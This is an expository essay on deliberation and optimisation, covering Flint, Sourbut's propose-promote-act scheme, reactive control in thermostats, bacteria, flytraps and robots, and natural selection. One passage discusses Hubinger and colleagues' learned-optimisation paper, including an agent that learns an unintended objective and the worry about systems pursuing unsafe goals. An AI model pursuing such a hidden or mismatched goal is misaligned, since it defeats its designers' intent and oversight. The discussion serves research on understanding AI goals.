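# Deliberation in optimising systems: how search, evaluation and action fit together, and how they differ from reactive control

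## What it means for a system to deliberate

A system deliberates when it generates several possible courses of action, gives some more weight than others, and acts on the result, whereas a reactive system carries out the one response it has to its situation. People deliberate when they choose a flat or vote on a bill, but the description is not limited to people, and researchers have applied it to animals, plants, insect colonies and computer programs. They disagree about how much internal structure a system needs to count as deliberating.

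### Optimising systems

Deliberation matters mainly because it can steer a system towards a particular kind of outcome, but many systems reach such outcomes without it. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint gives a definition that covers both kinds of system. He calls a physical system an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts on the slopes, even if something knocks it while it rolls. So is a building crew shut in with its materials and a blueprint, because if someone takes down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it in the morning. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, since moving one of them changes where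 they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because if something pushes it out of its orbit, it stays in the new one.

Flint's most exact example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly moves x a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)², whose gradient is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the gradient is −4, so with his step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses gradually approach 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it returns to the same answer. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. A negative guess leads to −1.414, a guess of exactly zero never moves because the gradient there is zero, and a guess of 30 overshoots further at every step. This correction is consistent with his definition, since he insists elsewhere in the essay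 that every basin has a boundary.

This definition does not specify how the system works inside. Flint argues against looking for a part that does the optimising. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from a lost branch, but it cannot be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The ball in the valley optimises without comparing any alternatives. Conversely, an animal could deliberate without optimising if it compared a dozen routes by some hopeless criterion and never ended up anywhere in particular. The definition is also only a proposal. According to *Defining optimization*, an undated research page, agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

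### Propose, promote, act

Oliver Sourbut's 2022 essay sequence *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* proposes an account of what happens inside goal-directed systems, based on features he found many of them had in common. He calls the analysis "speculative", admits that it feels somewhat vacuous to him, and claims no special insight into the algorithms his examples actually run. His account is therefore more a vocabulary than a finding, and it should be judged by whether it helps people predict what a system will do.

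An animal has to get from its den to a feeding ground, and it can go along the stream, over the ridge or through the wood.

*Propose* is the step that produces these candidates. Sourbut writes it as a function:

`Propose : S → Δ{X}, where {X} is never empty`

S is the system's present state, which for an animal includes its location, hunger and memories. X is a candidate, and the curly brackets mean a collection of candidates. The Δ means that the collection can depend partly on chance, so the same state may yield different collections. A simple way to build a collection is to draw one candidate at a time and pool the draws. Some systems choose from a fixed set, while others generate candidates as needed. Candidates need not be actions, as long as something later turns them into action.

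*Promote* gives each candidate a weight, V, and the weight can depend on the state as well as on the candidate:

`Promote : S → {X} → {V}`

The stream might get 2, the ridge 5 and the wood 3. A plain number is enough in most systems. Sourbut's exception is a committee, where it may matter who voted each way as well as how many.

*Act* takes the candidates, each paired with its weight, and produces activity, A:

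`Act : {X × V} → A`

Sourbut calls the time taken by one round of the three steps a moment. Its length depends on the system. It is perhaps a second for an animal at a fork in the path and a generation for a breeding population. In some systems, two of the steps happen as a single process, and an observer can separate them only conceptually.

Separating propose from promote is useful because they can fail independently. Suppose the animal scores routes perfectly, but each morning only two of the three, chosen at random, come to mind. One morning in three the ridge is missing, and the animal takes the wood instead. Its average falls from 5 to about 4.3, and better scoring could not recover the difference. Sourbut thinks most discussions of goal-directed behaviour focus too much on promotion and too little on where the candidates come from.

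### Scores, ranks and what to do with them

A system can promote candidates in two ways. It can score each one separately, either in turn or all at once, which Sourbut writes as `Evaluate : S → X → V`. Or it can sort the whole collection. For example, the animal compares the ridge with the wood and the wood with the stream, and arrives at an order (ridge, wood, stream) without scoring any of them.

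If a fourth route opens up, an animal that scores routes needs only one new score, while an animal that sorts them has to find the new route's place by comparing it with routes already in the order. An order also contains less information than scores do, because it places the ridge above the wood but leaves out by how much. An animal that only wants the best route doesn't need that information, but one that wants to spread its effort across routes according to merit does.

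The act step determines which of these the animal wants. A *selecting* system picks one candidate and drops the rest, so a selecting animal goes over the ridge. Sourbut calls such a system "optive" and splits its act step into `Opt : {X × V} → X`, which makes the pick, and `Enact : X → A`, which carries it out. A *reweighting* system, which he calls "promotive", keeps all the candidates and shifts weight among them. An animal that divides its trips in proportion to the scores makes 20 per cent of them along the stream, 50 per cent over the ridge and 30 per cent through the wood. Sourbut's standard example of reweighting is natural selection, in which fitter variants become more common and the others seldom vanish at once.

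On these scores, reweighting averages 3.8 a trip and selecting gets 5. But reweighting keeps the animal familiar with the other routes, which is useful if a landslide can close the ridge or if the scores were wrong to begin with. Sourbut regards the difference between selecting and reweighting as one of degree, and the arithmetic supports him. If the scores are cubed before dividing, the shares become 5, 78 and 17 per cent, and as the power rises further, nearly every trip goes over the ridge.

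When propose yields exactly one candidate, promote has only one option to select. Sourbut calls this limiting case a *reaction*. A reactive animal takes the route its wiring gives, so one built to follow the smell of water goes along the stream and one built to climb goes over the ridge. An observer that day could not tell the climber from the animal that compared all three routes. The stored mapping from situations to actions that a reactive animal follows is a *policy*. Sourbut counts reactions as degenerate deliberations, which means that even a rock fits the scheme, but he reserves "proper" deliberation for procedures with at least two candidates, which is also the ordinary sense of the word.

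Sourbut calls a system a *controller* if its action leaves it able to run the procedure again, as the animal will when it faces the same trip tomorrow. A controller that reacts in every round, as a thermostat does, is performing *reactive control*. *Planning* is deliberation over whole sequences of actions, in which the system uses a *world model*, an internal stand-in for its environment, to predict where each sequence would lead. An animal is planning if it thinks through the climb, the exposed summit and the descent before leaving its den. If it has only learned that the ridge is worth 5, it can still deliberate by comparing that number with the others, but it doesn't need to predict anything.

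### Where the idea comes from

Aristotle already describes the comparison of alternatives in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He holds that people deliberate about means and take the end as given, so a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Scholars still argue over whether he meant to rule out deliberation about ends altogether. If several means would work, people consider which is the easiest and best. If there is only one, they work out how to bring it about, then what would bring that about, and so on back to something they can do now. If they find that a step is impossible, for example because it requires money they cannot get, they give up the search.

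The case with several means fits Sourbut's definition easily, since the means are the candidates and the end supplies the criterion for promoting one of them. Sourbut likewise gives little attention to where goals come from. The case with a single means is harder to place, because Sourbut's definition depends on the number of candidates and this case, like a reaction, has only one at the top level. Aristotle still counts it as deliberation because the person is reasoning, and his definition depends on the investigation. He also holds that children and the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose, so his account would exclude the animal on the ridge however many routes it had compared.

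The psychologist Donald Campbell left reasoning out of his account. In 1960 he described creative thought, along with other ways of gaining knowledge, as "blind variation and selective retention", in which the mind produces variants without knowing in advance which will succeed and keeps those that do. Later researchers developed this into a comprehensive theory of human creativity (Simonton, 2001, *Creativity as cognitive selection*), but they continued to dispute how blind the variation has to be. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), Simonton wrote that the controversy over Campbell's theory was still unresolved after more than fifty years, and he suspected that neither side had defined its terms. He tried to clarify the matter by describing each idea with three quantities: the probability that the thinker comes up with it, how useful it finally proves,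 and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. For the animal, these would be how readily the ridge comes to mind, how good the ridge is, and how much the animal knew of that before trying it. The third quantity measures how well informed the propose step is.

Computer science gave the idea a form that a machine could run. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the published version of their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon treat a problem as a generator of possible solutions and a test that recognises an actual one. A program solves the problem by generating candidates until one passes. The generator is a propose step, and the test is a crude promote step with two weights, pass and fail. The test doesn't compare candidates with each other, so if the animal's pass mark is 3 and the wood comes to mind first, it takes the wood without considering the ridge.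 Generate-and-test finds a route that is good enough, but whether it considers more than one candidate depends on luck.

### Requiring an explicit objective

Other authors require more than candidates and weights. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine when a neural network, which a training algorithm adjusts until it performs some task well, is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function (a rule that gives each option its score) "explicitly represented within the system". Training algorithms and planning algorithms meet this definition, but networks that classify images generally do not.

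The search in this definition is the same process as propose and promote, but the definition also requires the weights to come from a stored objective. If the animal's brain stores something like "food gained minus danger faced" and calculates the weights 2, 5 and 3 from it, the animal meets Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition. Another brain might instead have three groups of cells, one for each route, which suppress one another until only one group is firing. This brain still promotes one of three candidates, so it deliberates in Sourbut's sense. But it may have no stored objective, and on a strict reading the 2019 definition excludes it.

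An explicit objective matters because it affects what a system will do in unfamiliar surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well, but in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives would lead the agent to different places. An observer could not tell from the agent's success in the original mazes which objective it had. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimiser by its internal structure, and distinguish this from its "behavioural objective", which an observer could infer from what the system does. Every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, though the bottle cap's is trivially to behave as a bottle cap does.

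The bottle cap is a stock example in this literature because it keeps water in a bottle, but nobody wants to call it an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues exclude it because no search goes on inside it; its designer did the searching. Flint excludes it because the water starts where it is supposed to end up, and a drop outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The two accounts disagree about the ball in the valley and the tree. Flint counts both as optimising systems, but the ball does no searching, and Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Sourbut disagrees with them about plants because he finds candidates and evaluation in the way some plants climb.

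In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic", said that optimisation is notoriously hard to define, and mentioned Flint's essay as another attempt. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a system that pushes coherently towards some unsafe goal, and they assume that internal search is enough to produce such coherence. In a footnote to the paper, they concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it, which is a more serious reservation about the definition.

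### Requiring that the organism do the weighing

Writing in the philosophy of biology, Desmond (2023) asks in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* when an organism is itself the cause of what it does. The usual answer is that an organism is an agent if it pursues goals, but he thinks this criterion is too broad. Natural selection can give an animal a goal-seeking routine much as an engineer gives one to a robot lawnmower, and the behaviour is then explained by selection, which has "pre-decided" it. For Desmond, agency begins when the inherited goals don't settle what to do and the organism has to weigh the courses of action itself.

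Desmond's example is a gazelle that is grazing when a lion comes near. The gazelle has inherited the goals of feeding and escaping but cannot pursue both at once, and when the lion is at a certain distance, neither goal outweighs the other. Desmond calls this state a symmetry, a term from physics. In hot iron, the atomic magnets have no preferred direction. As the iron cools, regions of it settle into one direction or another, although the laws of physics favour none. The gazelle breaks the symmetry in a similar way when it bolts or goes on grazing. It can weigh the two goals without thinking, through two inherited mechanisms that compete until the more strongly activated one prevails.

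Desmond's comparison with judges shows how demanding this condition is. A judge who follows a tariff (a quarter off the sentence for three mitigating circumstances, 30 per cent off for four) is calculating, and the real deliberation took place when a lawmaker wrote the tariff. Desmond says the same of maximising utility, where the deliberation is over once the options have their utilities and the rule is to take the highest. By that standard, the animal that reads off 2, 5 and 3 and heads for the ridge may not be deliberating. It depends on whether the animal reached those numbers by weighing hunger, danger and fatigue as they stood that morning, or inherited a formula for them. Desmond also disagrees with Aristotle's view that deliberation is about choosing the means to a fixed end, since he takes a single fixed end as a sign that somebody or something else has already decided.

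A sceptic can ask whether a rock balanced on a precipice makes a decision when the wind gets up and it falls to the left rather than the right. Desmond replies that Newton's laws had pre-decided the fall. This reply does not help much by itself, since physical laws govern gazelles as well, and he accepts that his account is compatible with determinism. He relies mainly on explanation, counting an organism as an agent in a given piece of behaviour if its own weighing explains that behaviour better than natural selection does. He concludes that no general criterion will sort agents from automata. A gazelle that moves off a little to see whether the lion follows may be deliberating or running an inherited routine for moments of indecision, and an observer could tell which only from details about the animal and its surroundings.

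The evidence so far is inconclusive. Peahens reject almost every peacock below a minimum number of eyespots, apparently following an inherited rule. Above that minimum, no single measured trait predicts which males they accept, and Desmond takes this as a hint that peahens weigh several signals for themselves. He grants that an inherited rule covering combinations of traits could produce the same pattern. With at least six visual traits and one vibration signal involved, such a rule would be hard to find even if it existed. The bacterium *E. coli* has separate receptors for different attractants and repellents and pauses when their signals conflict. Desmond withholds judgement on this case until someone has studied what makes individual cells go one way or the other.

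Desmond also makes a more theoretical argument, based on a proof that certain problems of deciding under incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them all. He infers that no set of commands could fully specify how an organism behaves under such conditions. This goes further than the proof, which concerns the search for the best course of action. An animal that merely does well enough could still be following a finite list of inherited rules.

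## Reactive control: pursuing a goal without comparing alternatives

A reactive system has one response for each situation, and by repeating these responses it can reach a goal and return to it after a disturbance. Thermostats, bacteria and carnivorous plants work this way, or nearly so. In the 1980s some roboticists argued that machines could do far more in the same way, and others replied that the list of responses would become impossibly long.

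### The thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below 19.5 °C and off when it is above 20.5 °C. It compares each sensor reading with these two thresholds and either switches the heater or leaves it as it is. The heater warms the room, which changes the next reading. Engineers call this loop negative feedback because the response opposes the error. If someone airs the room and the temperature falls to 17 °C, the heater runs until the room reaches 20.5 °C. The room, heater and thermostat together therefore form an optimising system in Flint's sense.

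At exactly 20 °C, the heater is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. The thermostat's situation therefore includes the position of its own switch as well as the temperature. The switch position is a very small memory. Reactive systems can have memories, and more complex ones make considerable use of them.

If the window stays open on a freezing night and the room loses heat faster than the heater supplies it, the thermostat keeps the heater on until morning. Closing the window would solve the problem, but the thermostat has no mechanism for generating that option. On an ordinary day, comparing alternatives would not help, because a program that simulated hundreds of heating schedules would find none that warms a cold room sooner than leaving the heater on.

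Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) points out that a real thermostat explicitly represents its target temperature, although one could build a similar device that did not. The thermostat still fails Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser because it does not search. A single step of gradient descent is also a reaction, because the algorithm computes one update and applies it without searching.

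### How bacteria climb a chemical gradient

The gut bacterium *E. coli*, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, reaches food without being able to steer towards it. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) explains this chemically guided movement. The cell has about six rotating filaments. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curving path, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a more or less random new direction. Runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second. A run tends to last longer if it takes the cell towards a higher concentration of an attractant, and lasts as long as usual if it takes the cell the other way. The cell drifts up the gradient because it spends more time swimming in good directions than in bad ones.

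To do this, the cell has to register whether the concentration is rising. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that its behaviour depends on the concentrations it met over the last four seconds. The cell weights the most recent second positively and the three before it negatively, and responds to the difference. If the concentration rises by one unit a second and the weights within each period are even, the average over the last second equals the concentration half a second ago, and the average over the three before it equals the concentration two and a half seconds ago. The difference is two units, so the run gets longer. In still, uniform fluid the difference is zero, whether the concentration is 10 units or 1,000.

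A cell that compared its front with its back would do worse. Berg explains that swimming always makes a cell absorb slightly more molecules in front than behind, so every direction would seem to be an improvement. The length of the memory is a compromise, because averaging over a longer period would reduce the effect of random fluctuations, but the cell would have tumbled several times before it had the average. Longer runs would not help either, because collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

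Several experiments support this account. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, suddenly moved bacteria from one uniform concentration of attractant to another. A drop made them tumble and a rise made them swim more smoothly, although there was no gradient in either case. Berg adds that *E. coli* ignores a decline if it is gradual enough. In another experiment that Berg describes, enzymes produced an attractant everywhere in the fluid at once. The cells' runs became longer in all directions, although a system that compared directions would have had no reason to prefer the one it was already following.

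The figures vary with the conditions and the method. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports later tracking of 2,551 cells of the same strain, with typical times of 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 seconds for tumbles. Individual cells also differ. In the related bacterium *Salmonella*, studies that pooled many cells had found upward runs about 1.5 times as long as downward ones. But *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* describes 23 cells that researchers followed individually, and some of them showed no difference.

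In Berg's simulation, a hundred cells swam at 20 micrometres a second for ten minutes each. On average, they moved up the gradient at 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8 per cent of their swimming speed. Some of this inefficiency would remain no matter how well the cell chose its direction, because it cannot hold a straight course.

### Is the bacterium trying out directions?

*E. coli* compares two concentrations but not two courses of action. Within one run the cell has a single direction, and after four seconds it retains nothing about the directions it tried before, so it never has two candidates to compare. Over a minute, though, it makes about fifty runs in different directions and stays longer on the good ones. An observer could describe this as a crude search, carried out in the water, that proposes directions and promotes the better ones.

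Sourbut counts many movements of single cells as reactions, but adds in a footnote that bacterial "twitching" may involve basic deliberation. He doesn't give his reasons, but refers the reader to his discussion of plant tendrils. In microbiology, twitching is a way of crawling over surfaces, in which the cell extends thin filaments that grip the surface, then retracts them to pull itself along.

Wheeler, Foster and Durham (2024), in *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients*, investigated how *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* steers when it twitches. A twitching cell moves less than a fifth of its own length in the minute or so it takes to respond, so comparing concentrations over time would give it little information. The researchers tracked about 10,000 cells at once in flowing fluid whose nutrient concentration changed over time but was almost identical at the two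 ends of each cell. The cells changed direction as often as they did in fluid of constant concentration, even when the concentration changed about 40 times as steeply. The researchers then exposed stationary cells to a gradient that kept switching direction, and followed a fluorescent protein that marks which end of the cell is about to lead. From these experiments they concluded that the cells compare concentrations along the length of their bodies.

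This finding partly supports Sourbut's doubt. A twitching cell can move in two directions, and the concentration at each end is evidence about moving that way, which is close to having two weighted candidates. But a single rule, "reverse if the rear is richer", would produce the same behaviour. To decide between these descriptions, researchers would need to know whether each end produces its own signal for moving and whether those signals then compete.

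### The Venus flytrap's count

The Venus flytrap catches insects with a hinged leaf with six sensitive hairs on its inner surface. Bending a hair normally sets off an electrical impulse. One impulse leaves the trap open, but a second within 15 to 20 seconds closes it in a fraction of a second (Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues, 2016, *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials*). A trapped insect that struggles keeps bending the hairs. The crickets in the study's experiments set off an average of 63 impulses in the first hour.

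To find out what the later impulses do, the researchers bent the hairs up to 60 times in an hour and measured the activity of certain genes four hours after the first impulse. Up to three impulses had little effect on the gene for a channel that takes up sodium from the prey, while 5 to 60 impulses raised its activity as much as 60-fold. It also took about five impulses to activate the genes for digestive enzymes, and their activity rose with the count. The plant therefore responds little to a false alarm and more to an insect that struggles for a long time, using a count and a few thresholds.

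The Venus flytrap needs memory to count contacts. *Physical intelligence as a new paradigm* attributes the short memory that closes the trap to brief rises in calcium inside the plant's cells, which act as a chemical clock. Rainer Hedrich, one of Böhm's co-authors, thinks the plant remembers the number of contacts for at least four hours, according to the University of Würzburg. The molecular basis of that longer memory had yet to be studied.

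The plant doesn't check whether it has caught anything. When Böhm and colleagues sprayed open traps with a substance that imitates the plant's touch hormone, the traps slowly closed and secreted digestive fluid without being touched. When they blocked the hormone, even 60 impulses did not activate the genes.

The trap responds to impulses, and the number of touches matters only through the impulses they set off. Burri, Saikia and colleagues (2020) showed in *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* that one touch can be enough, although people often describe the rule as two touches. They modelled how charge accumulates when a hair bends, and the model unexpectedly predicted that one touch at a moderate speed would set off two impulses. When they bent hairs with a small robot, single touches did close traps at speeds between about 0.03 and 4 radians a second. Holding a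 hair bent for 30 seconds never closed any of the 11 traps they tested, because only the initial movement set off an impulse.

### The digger wasp

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more famous example of reactive behaviour. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is underground, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, she will repeat this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. Ethologists use the term "fixed action pattern" for a stereotyped sequence of behaviour that runs to completion once triggered. On this interpretation, a cricket at the entrance triggers the inspection, and the wasp has no mechanism for tracking how often she has already inspected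 the burrow.

The observation goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett later made the story a standard illustration of mindless behaviour. In *The Sphex story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) traced it through the literature and found that the evidence had always been mixed. Fabre himself saw other wasps take the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Results also varied in later experiments, and the wasps did not normally repeat the routine endlessly. Keijzer also points to many other ways digger wasps adjust their behaviour to circumstances.

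Keijzer makes a strong case that the wasp is not a rigid automaton, but this does not show that it deliberates. A wasp that skips the inspection after the third interruption could be using a count and a threshold, as the flytrap does. Inspecting forty times is not necessarily stupid either, since a cricket that keeps moving may be a sign that something is wrong near the nest.

### Many options or one path

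Demski's essay divides these systems differently. A *selection* process can try many options and get feedback on each, and it only has to deliver a good one at the end. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly tries a possible solution and evaluates it. A *control* process follows one path, and everything it does counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets one flight, and a bad turn early on limits what it can do later.

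The difference affects how an observer can measure success. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. An observer of simulated annealing can compare the final solution with one drawn at random, but for a missile the other possibilities are flights that never happened, and the observer has to decide which of them to count.

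Demski tries several sharper definitions of selection and control and finds exceptions to each. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish them, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Whether earlier choices affect later options doesn't distinguish them either. A gambler choosing among slot machines has the same options on every turn, but Demski classes the problem as control because every pull costs money. He thinks the best proposal is that selection works offline, where only the end result matters, and control works online, where each outcome matters as it comes. But by that test natural selection, which he considers an obvious case of selection, looks more like control. He suggests that the distinction may separate two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and admits that he remains somewhat confused.

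Sourbut uses "control" more broadly, for any repeated procedure, so his controllers include an animal that compares three routes every morning. Control in Demski's sense can also include deliberation, as when a chess program has only one game to play but searches through many moves before making each one. In his missile example, Demski supposes, without being sure how real missiles work, that the missile tracks its target with a simple world model and calculates its course from a formula. Such a missile would be reactive even though it has a model and a goal, because the formula yields only one course.

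### Robots without a central planner

Early mobile robots typically used their sensors to build a model of the room, worked out a plan in the model, and then carried it out. They were slow, and the plan could be out of date before they had finished it. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1986) proposed building robots from layers that each connect sensors to motors directly. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a higher one sends it towards distant places. Each layer runs all the time, and the higher ones can override parts of the lower ones. If a higher layer fails, the robot still avoids obstacles.

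Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but it sent no message to the arm. Instead, the arm started reaching when the wheels stopped turning. The robot's position in the room coordinated the two parts, so they needed no shared plan. Brooks (1991) generalised the point in *Intelligence without Representation*, arguing that a robot does better to sense the world directly than to consult a model of it.

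Such a robot may not be purely reactive in Sourbut's sense, since two layers can issue conflicting commands and the wiring lets one of them through. But if the designer has fixed which layer takes priority, the robot does not assess which command would be better in a given situation.

Brooks designed his layers by hand. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers wanted a program to derive the robot's responses from a goal and a description of what each action does. The resulting universal plan specifies what to do in every situation the robot could encounter in its domain. If somebody knocks over the robot's tower of blocks, the robot doesn't have to replan, because the plan already covers a fallen tower. A universal plan is a policy, and the deliberation behind it happens before the robot starts work.

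### How large the table gets

Matthew Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* that a complete set of responses grows exponentially with the number of things the robot can observe. Each yes-or-no observation doubles the number of situations. With 20 observations there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations, and a computer can easily store a response for each. Sixty observations produce 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and a program that filled in a million responses a second would need about 36,500 years. Sixty is not many, since three yes-or-no sensors give that number if the right response depends on the last 20 readings from each.

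Many combinations of observations cannot occur, which helps to some extent. With eight blocks, there are 56 observations of the form "A is directly on B", which allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Physical constraints reduce these to 394,353 ways to arrange the blocks in stacks. But 20 blocks can be arranged in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways even in a single stack.

A robot could also store a short rule that generates the entries instead of the entries themselves. Ginsberg argued that this would not work in general, and a simple count supports him. With 20 binary observations and two possible actions, a policy is a string of 1,048,576 binary choices, so there are 2^1,048,576 policies. There are only 2^524,288 descriptions half as long as the table, so they can cover at most one policy in 2^524,288. Almost every possible policy therefore needs a description about as long as its table, whatever language the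 designer uses.

David Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that nobody wants a policy picked at random. Useful policies reflect regularities in the world, which a designer can exploit. He described a program, Blockhead, that solved Ginsberg's problem of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Blockhead focuses on a few relevant places, such as the block it needs next, and its rules refer to those places rather than to every block on the table. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), Schoppers defended universal plans as stores of decisions worked out in advance. The plans he had proposed were decision trees rather than tables with a row for each situation. The trees test only the conditions relevant to the next action, so one branch can cover many situations.

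The replies refute the claim that universal plans must be huge, but not Ginsberg's count, so whether a plan can be small depends on the task. If a thermostat reads the temperature as a 20-digit binary number, one comparison with a threshold replaces about a million entries. The flytrap reduces hours of struggling to a single count, and *E. coli* reduces four seconds of chemistry to a single difference. The plan's size also depends on the form of the rule. Suppose a robot must turn left when an even number of 20 lamps are lit and right otherwise. A decision tree that tests one lamp at a time needs about a million branches, because every lamp can change the answer. A rule that goes through the lamps once and tracks whether the number lit so far is odd or even needs one bit of memory.

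Compression cannot make up for missing observations. If a robot has no sensor for open windows, every situation with an open window shares an entry with one where the window is closed, however large the table is. A compact rule can also be slow to apply. A chess program is tiny compared with a table of the best move in every position because it works out its moves by searching during the game.

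## Generating candidates: natural selection and gradient descent compared

A chess program that searches during the game has to generate moves before it can compare them, and how well it plays depends on both steps. Natural selection and gradient descent handle these steps very differently. Natural selection generates candidates almost blindly and tests enormous numbers of them. Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, generates one candidate at a time without comparing it to alternatives. Under some conditions the two still move in the same direction on average, though researchers disagree about how significant this is.

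### Keeping the best of a sample

A simple way to deliberate is to draw several candidates at random, score them and keep the best. If the candidates' quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the scoring is perfect, the best of 10 candidates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates this average for the best of n candidates as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations, for samples of 2 to 100 million. The formula grows very slowly because it depends on the logarithm of a logarithm. Even the best of a million candidates is on average only about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

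Improving the generator's average candidate by one standard deviation raises the best of 100 candidates from 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations above the original mean. The old generator would need about 2,500 candidates to match that. Poor scoring also wastes candidates. If the correlation between score and true quality is only 0.5, the top scorer of 100 lies about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and perfect scoring would reach that level with about six candidates.

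The returns from sampling diminish less if a few candidates are far better than the rest. If the logarithm of quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on that log scale is worth less than 5 times as much as the typical one, and a candidate 3.2 standard deviations above is worth about 25 times as much. It can then be sensible to keep sampling for a long time.

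### Building on partial successes

Sampling works badly when a candidate is good only if many of its parts are right at once. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, adapts an example from Richard Dawkins in which a lock with 23 lettered wheels opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years on average to open the lock. If each wheel instead stayed put once it showed the right letter, the lock would open in about a minute and a half, or in about ten minutes if the wheels had to be set correctly in a fixed order.

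Adding more searchers barely helps random guessing. One person making a billion guesses can expect to match a target of about 6 letters, and a billion people making a billion guesses each can expect to match one of about 12.

The faster method, which Arthur calls cumulative selection, changes both steps. Each new candidate starts from the best one so far, and the evaluation, unlike an ordinary lock, gives credit for a partial match. Letters that are already right must also stay right most of the time. If they are lost above a certain rate, which Arthur calls the error threshold, the search becomes effectively random again.

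Arthur and Dawkins use the lock to estimate how long something complex would take to arise from small changes, and neither claims that evolution has a particular target. Evolution is also more restricted than the lock, because every intermediate form has to survive. Arthur compares this with turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. Four changes are enough if any string is allowed, but a route made only of English words can be longer (HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and some pairs of words may have no route at all.

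### Natural selection in three steps

In natural selection, mutation is the propose step. When organisms reproduce, copying errors produce variants of their genomes. Survival and reproduction then evaluate the variants. If variant i has frequency p_i and its carriers leave w_i offspring on average, its frequency in the next generation is

`p_i' = p_i × w_i / w̄`

where w̄ is the average for the whole population. Variants that do better than average become more common. The same births and deaths evaluate the variants, change their weights and put the result into effect, so promote and act are a single process here. And since the next generation can also mutate and reproduce, natural selection is a controller in Sourbut's sense.

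A haploid organism carries one copy of each gene. If carriers of a variant in such an organism leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and the variant starts at 1 per cent of the population, then w̄ is 1.0005 and the variant's share rises to about 1.05 per cent in the next generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent means raising that ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 188 generations. The variant reaches half the population after about 94.

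This calculation starts with a variant that many organisms already carry. A new mutation begins in one organism, so chance matters much more. Suppose the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, with a mean of 1.05 for carriers and 1 for everyone else. The first carrier then has a 35 per cent chance of leaving no offspring. In a large population, the variant has about a 91 per cent chance of eventually dying out, even though it is an improvement. It has to arise by mutation about 11 times, on average, before it takes hold.

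Natural selection generates variants blindly and evaluates them noisily. It "promotes" fitter variants only on average, and a single organism's success is weak evidence about its genome. Sourbut argues that this is why natural selection needs so many generations and organisms.

### Which mutations arise

Biologists call mutation random because it does not tend to produce the variants an organism needs. But some mutations are much more common than others, and this mutation bias can affect the outcome of evolution as much as fitness does.

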